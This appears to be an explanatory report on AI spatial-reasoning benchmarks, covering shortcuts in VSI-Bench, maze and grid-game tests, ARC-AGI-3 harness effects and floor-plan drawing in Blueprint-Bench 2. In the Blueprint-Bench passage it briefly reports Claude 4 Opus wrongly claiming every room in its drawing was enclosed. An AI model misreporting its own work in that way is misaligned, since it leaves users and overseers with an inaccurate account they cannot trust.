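Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score in the first results, 45.4. GPT-4o scored 34.0, the same as a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, and seven of the twelve freely available models did worse. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.6 and GPT-5 scored 55.0 in tests by Cai and colleagues. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did no better, scoring 52.5 in *ChainSpace*, so general-purpose models stopped improving on this test for a while.

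The next jump in scores came from specialised training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, used templates modelled on VSI-Bench's to generate 590,000 questions about rooms and other scenes, mostly from scans and simulated interiors. They fine-tuned a modest-sized model on a mix of these and general video questions, and it scored 67.5. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports 68.8 for the best SenseNova-SI model. Both scores are still more than ten points below the human score.

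The scores by task show where the remaining gap lies. The model scores in the table come from the Cambrian-S paper and cover the full benchmark, while people answered only a sample of its questions.

| Task | Always the commonest answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cambrian-S | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 29.9 | 64.3 | 74.9 | 60.4 |
| Distance between two objects | 32.0 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 47.0 |
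| Floor area of a room | 33.1 | 42.8 | 72.2 | 45.9 |
| Counting objects | 62.1 | 43.8 | 73.2 | 94–100 |
| Which object is closest to another | 25.1 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 94–100 |
| Direction of an object from another position | 47.9 | 47.8 | 76.2 | 94–100 |
| Order in which objects appear | 25.2 | 71.3 | 80.1 | 94–100 |
| Planning a route | 28.4 | 45.9 | 41.8 | 94–100 |

Cambrian-S beats people on all three estimation tasks and trails them on everything else. It does worst on route planning, the only VSI-Bench task missing from its training questions, where it also trails Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its developers cite its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 36.0 on that task, as evidence that the skill generalises. Some of it probably does, but the gains were far larger on the tasks it trained on, and the table doesn't show whether training taught the model to perceive rooms or to know what VSI-Bench answers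 look like.

### Typical sizes and lopsided answers

The simplest check is a blind test, in which the model gets the question but no images. Yang and colleagues ran one in 2024. Without the film, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score fell from 45.4 to 32.3. On questions about object size, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 53.5 with the film and 52.5 without it.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, attribute results like these to two kinds of shortcut: knowledge the model already has, such as typical sizes, and any regularity it can pick up in the benchmark's questions and answers.

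A model can score well on questions about bed length without watching the film. In VSI-Bench the longest side of a bed averages 216.1 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 17.2. If a model always answers 216 and the bed is 200 centimetres long, the error is 8% of the true length and the answer scores 0.9 in mean relative accuracy. For an unusually short bed of 182 centimetres, the error is 18.7% and the same answer still scores 0.7. If bed lengths follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 182 and 250 centimetres, and always answering 216 scores at least 0.7 on all of those.

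Guessing the average size fails for objects that vary a lot. Ceiling lights average 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8, so always answering 72 scores 0.2 for a light of 128 centimetres and 0 for one of 40. But enough household objects, like beds, vary little in size for the method to work overall. Brown and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict an object's size from the category named in the question, using the answers to other questions in the benchmark. It relied almost entirely on each category's average size and scored 61.4, compared with 60.4 for people who watched the films.

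The counting questions allow the other kind of shortcut. The benchmark leaves out objects that appear only once in a room, so the smallest possible answer is 2, and more than half of the answers are 2. Always answering "2" gets full marks on those questions and 40% credit when the true number is 3, for an average score of 62.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.8 with the films. LongVILA-8B, a small open model that often answers "2", scored 47.4 without the films and 18 points lower with them.

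### Training on the test set

A blind test measures only what a model already knows. To measure what a model could learn from the benchmark's regularities, Brown and colleagues trained on the test set, as their title recommends. They split the VSI-Bench questions at random into five parts, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test. The advice is deliberately provocative and meant for benchmark designers, who can run this check before release, whereas a company that trained a product this way would be cheating.

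The training raised the text-only model, Qwen2-7B, from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, with gains of 13.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 21.9 on numerical ones. Its new score is close to the 45.4 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which led the original results, but the two scores are averaged differently, and Qwen2-7B's score on each multiple-choice question was the probability it gave to the right option. Because questions about the same room might reveal each other's answers, the researchers also tried keeping each room's questions in a single part of the data, and the overall gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

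Training helped less on other benchmarks. The designers of MMStar had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. The same model started at 24.2 there, close to its 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training added only 5.4 points. An ordinary blind test, without the training, would therefore have rated the two benchmarks as about equally hard to answer without the images or video. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

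A model taking VSI-Bench in the normal way never sees the benchmark's answers, but it may well have seen similar ones, because the same scan collections and templates also produce training data. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions from rooms outside the benchmark and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on them. Its score with the films rose by about 20 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without them rose nearly as much, from 25.9 to 44.7.

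Cambrian-S had the same sort of training on a larger scale. Brown and colleagues tested a pre-release version, which scored 66.1 with the films and 46.9 without. Its score without the films was the highest among the seven models they tested this way.

### Removing the biased questions

The method also gives each question a bias score, based on how well the blind model did on it when it was held out. A designer can delete the questions with the highest scores. Deletion changes the pattern among the remaining questions, so Brown and colleagues' procedure removes a batch, retrains the blind model and rescores the rest, repeating until it reaches a set limit.

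They built the released cleaned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, more directly, with hand-written filters for each type of question. One filter removes objects whose size is close to the average for their category. Others are based on how often an option is the right answer. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

On the 2,362 questions that remained, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the films and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The films therefore added 16.7 points instead of 12.4. When the researchers deleted the same share of questions at random, the gain stayed at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions they removed. The automatic procedure raised the gain less, to about 14 or 15 points.

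Models without specialised training lost less. In the Cambrian-S paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 51.5 to 49.1, while Cambrian-S, which had specialised training, dropped from 67.5 to 59.9. This cut Cambrian-S's lead from 16 points to 11. Much of the lead remained, so Cambrian-S did learn something about rooms beyond their usual dimensions.

The cleaned set keeps nearly all the easy questions about direction but drops 86% of the medium ones, and its objects are odder than those in an ordinary home. The human score of 79.2 comes from the original questions, and people who rely on typical sizes would probably lose points on the cleaned set too. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat their own test on the cleaned set. Some shortcuts remain, since the blind score is 32.0.

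### Videos that last for hours

VSI-Bench videos are short, and each shows a single scene. The Cambrian-S paper introduced two tests that use much longer videos and are designed so that a model can't succeed just by taking in more frames.

For the recall test, annotators used an image editor to add an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four spots in a film of a room. They joined this film to other room tours to make videos of 10 minutes to four hours. The model has to choose the order in which the object appeared in those spots. For the counting test, they joined VSI-Bench clips into videos of up to two hours, and the model has to give the total number of one kind of object, such as chairs, across all the rooms.

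On one-hour videos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5 on recall and 10.9 on counting. Guessing among the four recall options would score 25. Gemini's counts stayed small however many objects there were. Two-hour videos were too long for it to process. Cambrian-S scored 38.3 on recall with ten-minute videos and 6.0 with one-hour videos. The second score is so far below guessing that the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Cambrian-S scored near zero on counting at every length.

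Yang and colleagues then gave Cambrian-S an extra component that predicts the next frame and treats a large prediction error as surprise. In the recall test, the system compresses unsurprising frames to save memory. In the counting test, it treats a surprising frame as the start of a new room, counts what it has seen, and clears its memory. It adds up the counts at the end. The modified system scored 45.0 on ten-minute recall, 40.0 on one-hour recall, and about 42 on ten-minute counting.

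Within weeks, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues found shortcuts in both tests, which they described in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025). For recall they used only SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. Their program picks the four frames that best match "teddy bear", keeps them in order, and checks which place each one matches. It has no language model and no representation of a room, and it scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones.

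For counting, they played each ten-minute video several times in a row. Repeating a video doesn't change the number of different chairs in it, but Cambrian-S counted them again on every pass. Its score fell from 42.0 to 3.6 with two extra passes and to zero with five. The method had worked on the original test because no room there appears twice.

The Cambrian-S team replied, in an appendix to the critique, that the recall program is like using a search function to find a word hidden in a long document, and that its success doesn't show the test is useless for models that have to remember. They added that they had meant the model to watch without knowing what the question would be. That fairly describes their aim, but a program could still pass by storing a compact summary of every frame (14,400 of them for four hours at one per second) and searching the summaries once the question arrives.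 They conceded the point about counting. They had left out repeated rooms on purpose because including them makes a general solution much harder to find, and they said the next version should probably have them.

### Knowing how long a bed is

Using typical object sizes is a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure sight alone. People use them too, and someone who glimpses a bed through a doorway and estimates its length at about two metres is making a good spatial judgement. In the VSI-Bench paper, Yang and colleagues include common sense about object sizes in their definition of spatial reasoning, and Cai and colleagues treat it as part of metric measurement. The Cambrian-S paper also argues that relying on such knowledge isn't merely a drawback.

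This is a fair defence of the bed questions, but not of the counting questions, where answering "2" scores well largely because of a rule about which objects the program leaves out. Even for beds, typical sizes don't help someone who needs to know whether a particular bed fits an alcove, because that depends on the 20 centimetres by which it differs from the average.

High scores on VSI-Bench are therefore less trustworthy than low ones. GPT-5 beat people at estimating object sizes, but so did the program that knew only category averages, so GPT-5's lead is no evidence that it measures better by eye. Shortcuts mostly raise scores, so they are unlikely to explain a low one. GPT-5 does little better than guessing on questions about directions from another position, which people nearly always answer correctly, so the model really is worse at that task.

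A high score is informative when reported with the same model's blind score on the same questions. On the cleaned set, the pre-release Cambrian-S scored 58.3 with the films and 32.3 without them. The 26-point gain from the films is the best available figure for how much the model can work out from a film of a room.

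## Mazes and grid games: spatial problems solved as text

A maze on a grid is much simpler than a filmed room, whose layout a model has to piece together from a few dozen frames. The whole maze is in view, every square is either open or blocked, and rows of letters can record everything that matters. Leading models now do very well on such puzzles, apparently by writing the maze out as text and then searching it square by square.

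### A hundred maze pictures

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested about 20 combinations of model and setting on MazeBench, a set of 110 program-generated maze pictures. The mazes range from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 squares and differ in how many walls and traps they contain. In 31 of them, no route leads from the start to the treasure. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and the results for the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from April.

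For each picture, the models had to report whether a route existed, how long the shortest one was, and its exact moves. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts were right. The prompt ruled out tools and code, so the models had to work out their answers in text.

The main variable was the reasoning budget, the amount of intermediate text a model may write before it answers. The table gives the number of mazes solved out of the 100 in the core set, which excludes the ten largest mazes.

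| Model | No reasoning | Low budget | Medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, solved 79 mazes. Without reasoning, no model solved more than 15, fewer than the 28 a program would get right by always answering "no route". Eight of the 15 that GPT-5.5 solved were nearly empty grids with a straight route. The models tended to report a route instead. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so in 25 of the 28 core mazes that have none.

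### Searching a maze in words

Rodríguez Salgado's explanation is that the models first turn the picture into a grid of text and then try out routes in it. The "BFS" in the paper's title stands for breadth-first search, the textbook way to find a shortest route. Here is a small maze as text, with S for the start, G for the goal and # for a wall:

```
    1 2 3 4 5
1   S . # . .
2   # . # . #
3   . . . . .
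4   . # # # .
5   . . # G .
```

The search starts at S and marks every open square one move away, then every new square one move from those, and so on until it marks G. The table gives each square as (row, column).

| Moves from S | Squares reached for the first time | Total reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,2) | 2 |
| 2 | (2,2) | 3 |
| 3 | (3,2) | 4 |
| 4 | (3,1), (3,3) | 6 |
| 5 | (4,1), (3,4) | 8 |
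| 6 | (5,1), (2,4), (3,5) | 11 |
| 7 | (5,2), (1,4), (4,5) | 14 |
| 8 | (1,5), (5,5) | 16 |
| 9 | (5,4), the goal | 17 |

The shortest route has nine moves: right, down, down, right, right, right, down, down, left. To find it, the search checked the four neighbours of 16 squares (64 checks) and followed two dead ends, to the bottom left and top right. Because the search marks squares in order of distance, the first route to reach G can't be longer than any other.

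The models' own searches look messier. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out the maze row by row, tried a route, ran into a wall and tried another. It found routes of 11 and 15 moves and chose the shorter one. Comparing routes this way doesn't rule out an even shorter one. The attempt also failed because Opus had copied the 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10.

Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct text grid in place of the image, to separate reading the maze from finding a path through it. Unlike a blind test, this removes the picture but keeps its information. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes instead of 31 with the same reasoning budget, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2, so reading the picture was the main obstacle for these models.

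The evidence that GPT-5.5 and Gemini work in the same way is less direct and only circumstantial, because OpenAI and Google keep their models' reasoning hidden and the traces that Rodríguez Salgado quotes come from Claude models. Scores rise steeply when a model is allowed to write, and long routes cause failures. Telling models to trace the route by eye, without a text grid, didn't help either. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with that instruction and 19 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began listing rows and columns despite the same instruction.

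Rodríguez Salgado also argues that a person sees the route in seconds, so a model that needs thousands of words must be doing something else. But MazeBench has no human baseline, and finding the shortest route and listing every move correctly is much harder than finding any way through. Effort that grows with problem size also doesn't distinguish models from people, who take longer to mentally rotate an object through a larger angle.

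### Twenty squares by twenty

GPT-5.5 solved only four of the ten largest mazes. Three of those four have no route, so a program that always answered "no route" would have solved three. Of the seven mazes that have a route, GPT-5.5 solved one, in 37 moves. It wrongly reported that another had no route, and on two more it reached the length limit before finishing its answer.

The test limited GPT-5.5 to 8,192 tokens. A 20 × 20 grid has 400 squares, about half of them open, so a full search takes around 800 checks. That allows about ten tokens per check, without counting the tokens needed to copy out the grid. Part of the collapse therefore reflects the token limit rather than the model's ability.

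On the other three mazes, GPT-5.5 gave the right length, but the marking program rejected its list of moves. Rodríguez Salgado counts these as wrong paths, though some could have been correct, because the program stored at most 50 shortest routes for each maze and a large grid can have more.

### Space described in words

Text puzzles don't require models to read a picture, and the best models are close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* has program-generated problems about a flat grid world, with both viewer-centred and map-like questions. GPT-5.4 scored 99% on it, and the runner-up, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, scored about 85%. The benchmark is now archived. GPT-5.5 has the top score, 93.8%, on the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, and nine of the 16 models tested made no mistakes on relations between objects.

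Writing a maze as text removes only some of the spatial work, and how much depends on the format. In *SpatialBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes from a list of connected squares but only 34% from a grid of characters. A list of connections gives the possible moves directly. In a character grid, the square directly below another comes a row later in the text, so the model has to keep count to work out that the two touch.

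### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games, in March 2026. Unlike mazes, whose rules are known from the start, these games come with no instructions. Each level is a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares. The player has up to seven actions and must find out what they do, what counts as winning, and how to achieve it. In one game, the player turns a carried symbol until it matches a target. In another, the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflections fill a shape.

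Models from early 2026 mostly failed because they misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5 mistaking the symbol-matching game for Breakout, an arcade game with a bat and ball. Opus cleared the first level of another game despite misunderstanding what a click does, but the next level depended on the real rule, and Opus never recovered.

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. For a game with L levels of which the player completes the first k, it is

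score = min( Σ l , Σ l × min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²) ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

where both sums run over the completed levels l = 1 to k, hₗ is the human baseline for level l in actions, and aₗ is the number the player used. Later levels weigh more. Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a model completes four of them, using 20 actions on each of the first three and 40 on the fourth. The first three earn 1 + 2 + 3 points. The fourth earns 4 × (20/40)² = 1. The total is 7 out of a possible 21, or 33%, although the model finished two thirds of the levels.

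ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. That median counts as 100%. An ordinary player scores lower, because the median excludes people who gave up on the level, and anyone slower than the median loses points. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored about 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring formula does make an average well under 100% likely.

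A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The alternative harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex also let a model run programs. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the same name in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a plan before making a move.

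ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for its own testing. The table also lists an earlier OpenAI model's results on the 25 public games.

| Model and games | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Standard | 13.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Keeps reasoning between turns | 38.3 | OpenAI |
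| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Codex | 62.3 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Schema | 96.7 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | Standard | 62.7 | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | Keeps reasoning between turns | 99.9 | ARC Prize |

The same model can therefore score 13% or 97% on the same games, depending on the software around it. Astra's two scores are each the best of six reasoning settings. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the harness that kept its earlier thinking and 35.2% in the standard one. In these games, keeping earlier thinking raised the score far more than reasoning longer about the next move.

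When its reasoning was kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of the games in notes. One records the turn number, the player's position (24,20), and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Others list planned changes to the parts of a mechanism in a shorthand Astra had made up for that game. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, also turned the games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

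These games are spatial in a narrow sense. Players have to turn and reflect shapes, fit pieces together and plan routes, which covers part of what Cai and colleagues call deformation and assembly, along with relations within one view. But objects have no size in metres and no hidden back, and no question depends on another viewpoint. The position of every square is exact, and according to OpenAI, the model receives the frames as text. A high score mostly shows that a model can discover rules and use them efficiently. ARC Prize also notes that its games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

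### A 3D maze world, read as text

Two other benchmarks share the name MazeBench. The one in *AlphaMaze* (2025) has 100 short mazes with routes of at most 13 moves. Jonathan and David Pappas released the other in July 2026. It is a three-dimensional game with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. The rooms contain lifts, bridges, springs, blocks to push and ice to slide on, and the player has to work out how each behaves.

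Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on it in Codex and in Schema. They used the version that draws each room in text characters and lets the player rotate the camera.

| Player | Gems out of 100 | Rooms visited out of 256 | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 23 | 113 | 20,673 |
| Astra in Schema | 33 | 139 | 27,819 |
| Top 50 human players | 29 (median) | about 137 (median) | 65,876 (average) |

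Unlike most human baselines, this one overstates typical performance. The 50 people are the best on a public leaderboard and had played for 37 hours on average, so a typical player would collect far fewer gems. Astra in Codex collected fewer gems than they did, while Astra in Schema collected more, with fewer than half as many actions. However, each result comes from a single run, and the lead is only four gems. No player or model solved most of the world.

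Schema's advantage grew with time. After 10,000 actions, both versions of Astra had visited 95 rooms. Over the next 10,000, the Schema version added 38 rooms and 13 gems, while the Codex version added 18 rooms and five gems. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the program, which was 2,012 lines long after about 20,000 actions. A variant that kept its knowledge in prose had 6,133 lines of notes by then.

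In one of their examples, the player slides on ice until something stops them. Astra learned this around action 2,600 and wrote it into the program. Some 25,000 actions later it came to an unfamiliar ice maze, added the layout to its program and ran a search algorithm to find a route. The search returned 38 moves, and every one went as predicted. This is the same method as in the small maze above, except that ordinary code does the checking without the model writing it out. On one ARC-AGI-3 level, such a search went through 795 distinct states to find a 15-move plan.

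### A strategy or a detour

Rodríguez Salgado reads the maze results as a warning that high accuracy doesn't imply human-like spatial understanding. That is right, but whether it matters depends on what the score is used for. Navigation software finds routes by searching a network of roads, and people don't fault it for not picturing the streets. People do something similar when they draw a floor plan on squared paper before moving furniture. If a model can turn a problem into an exact description and solve it in that form, it has solved the problem. The ice maze supports this view, because the rule carried over to a room Astra had never seen.

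The other reading is that the method works only where an exact description is easy to get. In the Claude results, when the grid was wrong, the model confidently searched a maze that didn't exist. A photograph of a living room doesn't even have a correct grid to find, so the model would have to estimate every position itself. That is hard to do, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got none of the longest distances right in its maps of filmed rooms.

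Astra's scores fit the same pattern. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but correctly answered only 27.4% of the distance questions about recorded scenes in Ropedia Xperience 2. The two tests differ in more than their input, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large is consistent with a model that reasons well about positions it is given but often can't work them out from a picture.

Astra's success at Portal, a first-person puzzle game in a realistic 3D world where the player steps through linked holes in walls, is weak evidence against this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished the game on its own in 24 hours, using $571 in tokens. But Portal came out in 2007 and the web is full of step-by-step solutions, so Astra may have known the way through many of its rooms before it started. The rooms of the 3D MazeBench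 were new in July 2026, which makes them a better test, and Astra got its best result there by reading them as text.

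## From apartment photographs to floor plans: Blueprint-Bench 2

The photographs in a property listing usually show enough to sketch the apartment's floor plan, but no single one shows the whole layout. A door at the edge of one photograph may appear standing open in another, and whoever draws the plan has to recognize it as the same door before joining the two rooms. *Blueprint-Bench 2* (Andon Labs, 2026) tests AI models on drawing such plans for 50 apartments. Unlike a maze, the photographs don't give the model an exact layout to copy, so it has to infer one. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 1 is a perfect plan.

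### Twenty photographs, one plan

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In Blueprint-Bench 2, each agent looks through about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws a plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. It does all 50 apartments in one session, with coding tools and a notepad that it keeps from one apartment to the next, where it can record strategies, common patterns and lessons from earlier plans.

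The drawing style comes from the first version of the test, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, September 2025). Walls are black lines, doors are green lines, and every room has one red dot in the middle. Walls and doors must enclose each room completely. Plans leave out windows and furniture, and walk-in closets count as rooms but wardrobes don't. The correct plans are the official ones from the apartment listings, redrawn in this style.

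With these rules, a simple program can read a plan. It fills outwards from each red dot until it meets black or green pixels, and the filled area is the room. It counts the pixels in each room to rank the rooms by size, then looks along the walls for green to find which two rooms each doorway joins. Petersson and colleagues first tried language models for this step, but their output included connections between neighbouring rooms with no door between them. It also often listed the living room as the largest when it wasn't.

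### How the score treats rooms and doorways

The program compares the two plans on six points and combines them into a weighted average.

| Sub-score | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Connections (Jaccard similarity) | 50% | Which pairs of rooms share a doorway |
| Degree | 20% | How many doors each room has |
| Density | 10% | The share of all possible room pairs that a doorway joins |
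| Room count | 10% | The number of rooms |
| Door count | 5% | The number of doors |
| Orientation | 5% | The mix of horizontal and vertical doors on the plan |

Jaccard similarity is the number of doorways that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the apartment has five doorways and the model draws five, four of them correctly, then six different doorways appear in at least one plan and the sub-score is 4/6, or 0.67. The mistake lowers the score twice, because the model has added a false connection and left out a true one.

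The 2025 program matches drawn rooms to real ones by size rank, ignoring room type. Room 1 is the largest on each plan, room 2 the second largest, and so on. If a drawn plan gets the size order wrong, its doorways can therefore be counted as wrong too.

Suppose an apartment has six rooms, ranked from largest to smallest: living room (1), bedroom (2), kitchen (3), hall (4), bathroom (5) and a second bathroom off the bedroom (6). The table shows how the program records the five doorways on the true plan and on two others. Each of the other two has every doorway in the right place but contains one mistake about size.

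| Doorway | True plan | Kitchen drawn larger than bedroom | Bathroom drawn larger than hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to living room | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Hall to bedroom | 2–4 | 3–4 | 2–5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 3–4 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Hall to bathroom | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Bedroom to second bathroom | 2–6 | 3–6 | 2–6 |
| Pairs shared with the true plan | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Connections sub-score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

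Making the kitchen slightly too big lowers the main sub-score by a third. Making the bathroom slightly bigger than the hall lowers it by three quarters, because four of the five doorways lead off the hall. Petersson and colleagues acknowledge this double penalty as a limitation. It probably applies to the second version too, which has the same six sub-scores and weights, though Andon Labs' description doesn't specify how the program pairs up the rooms.

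Andon Labs then rescales the weighted average so that a baseline plan scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. The usual way to do this is to subtract the baseline's raw score and divide by 1 minus that score, as in chance-adjusted accuracy. If the baseline's raw score were 0.4, the plan with the oversized kitchen would score at most 0.72 and the plan with the oversized bathroom at most 0.38, even with full marks on the other five sub-scores. The leaderboard shows any result at or below the baseline as 0.

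In the 2025 test, the baseline that Andon Labs calls random consisted of typical floor plans that AI models generated without any photographs. That makes it a blind test like the one for VSI-Bench. If Blueprint-Bench 2 uses the same kind of baseline, a score above 0 means the photographs helped.

### From near zero to the human baseline

In the 2025 test, most models scored no better than the plans drawn without photographs. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 did better by a statistically reliable margin, but all the models scored far below people. Some failures had little to do with spatial reasoning. GPT-4o left out the red dots, and Google's image generator Nano Banana kept drawing furniture and windows, so the program couldn't read their plans properly.

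The people in that test had gone back to the photographs and corrected their drawings, whereas the models produced theirs in one attempt. Petersson and colleagues therefore let two models revise their work too, in a computer environment with the photographs in a folder. This didn't help much. GPT-5 looked at every photograph, wrote a script to draw the plan, and submitted the result without looking at it. Claude 4 Opus checked its drawings and fixed some mistakes, but its first attempts were worse than GPT-5's and its final plans were not reliably better than the baseline. In one case it wrongly reported that every room was fully enclosed.

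The second version, which Andon Labs released in May 2026, tests only agents. The table shows selected leaderboard entries as of late October.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
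| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.067 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.000 |

GPT-5.5 led at the launch. In June, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 0.386 and that every model scored well below the human baseline. Four months later, the 0.2 gap had closed. All of these models worked in the same agent format, so the format alone can't explain the rise.

Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the scores of successive record-holding models and found a gain of 0.04 a month. The line accounts for 85% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.85). A line through record-holders tends to fit well, because each record is by definition higher than the last. Across the full leaderboard, newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored a tenth of a point below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

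The record seems unlikely to reach a perfect score in about ten months, as it would if it kept rising from 0.586 at 0.04 a month. Photographs don't always show which of two similar rooms is larger, so even a very good observer would probably lose some points, and gains may slow as models approach whatever the practical limit is.

### Twelve apartments and a shared score of 0.586

The tie with people is based on a small sample. People drew plans for 12 of the 50 apartments, while each model's score is an average over all 50. Those 12 may have been easier or harder than the rest, and checking this would require the models' scores on the same 12. The human average could also be off by chance. If human scores varied between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would be uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction, and the resulting range of 0.47 to 0.70 would include the scores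 of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Each agent keeps its notes throughout the session, so a bad rule it writes down after the third apartment can hurt its results on the next 47. The 50 results are therefore not fully independent, and a model's average could be noticeably different in a second run.

The human score is also far below 1. In the 2025 test, people connected the rooms correctly in every plan they drew, but they lost points for ranking some rooms wrongly by size. Such mistakes lower the score a lot, as the example of the hall and the bathroom shows. Petersson and colleagues suspected that a different scoring method would have made the human lead much larger.

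Floor area is also something people estimate poorly compared with models, as the VSI-Bench scores showed. So a model could match the human score on Blueprint-Bench by ranking room sizes better while still putting some doorways in the wrong place. Its plan would then be less useful than a person's to someone who needs to know whether the bathroom opens off the hall or the bedroom. The leaderboard gives only the combined score, so it can't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon and people make the same mistakes.

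The score doesn't depend on rotation or reflection, so a plan that is the exact mirror image of the apartment gets full marks, although anyone who followed it would turn left where they should turn right. Other benchmarks treat a mirrored room as a different room. Room shapes and real lengths don't affect the score either, and areas matter only through the ranking of rooms by size, so a plan with a high score can be useless for checking whether a sofa fits. Petersson and colleagues also tried comparing the outlines of the walls, but found that this gave small mistakes large and unpredictable penalties.

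### What a model knows before it looks

Apartment layouts resemble one another. The hall usually leads to most of the other rooms, a second bathroom often opens off a bedroom, and a bathroom rarely leads to the kitchen. So someone who knew only that an apartment has two bedrooms, a kitchen and a bathroom could draw a plausible plan.

The baseline removes part of this advantage, because the models that drew its plans without photographs had the same general knowledge, but they didn't know which rooms each apartment contains. A model with photographs can recognise a bathroom from the tiles and a bedroom from the bed, count the rooms, and connect them in the usual way without working out where the camera stood. According to Andon Labs, all models got room counts about 90% right in the first results, and strong and weak models differed mainly in how well they connected the rooms. A stricter blind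 test would give a model the list of rooms in each apartment but no photographs.

The notepad may help here as well. Andon Labs reports that the best models use it to build up structured knowledge of typical apartment layouts as they go. By the fiftieth apartment, part of a model's score could therefore come from knowing what this collection of apartments is like. People who drew 12 plans had less opportunity to learn this.

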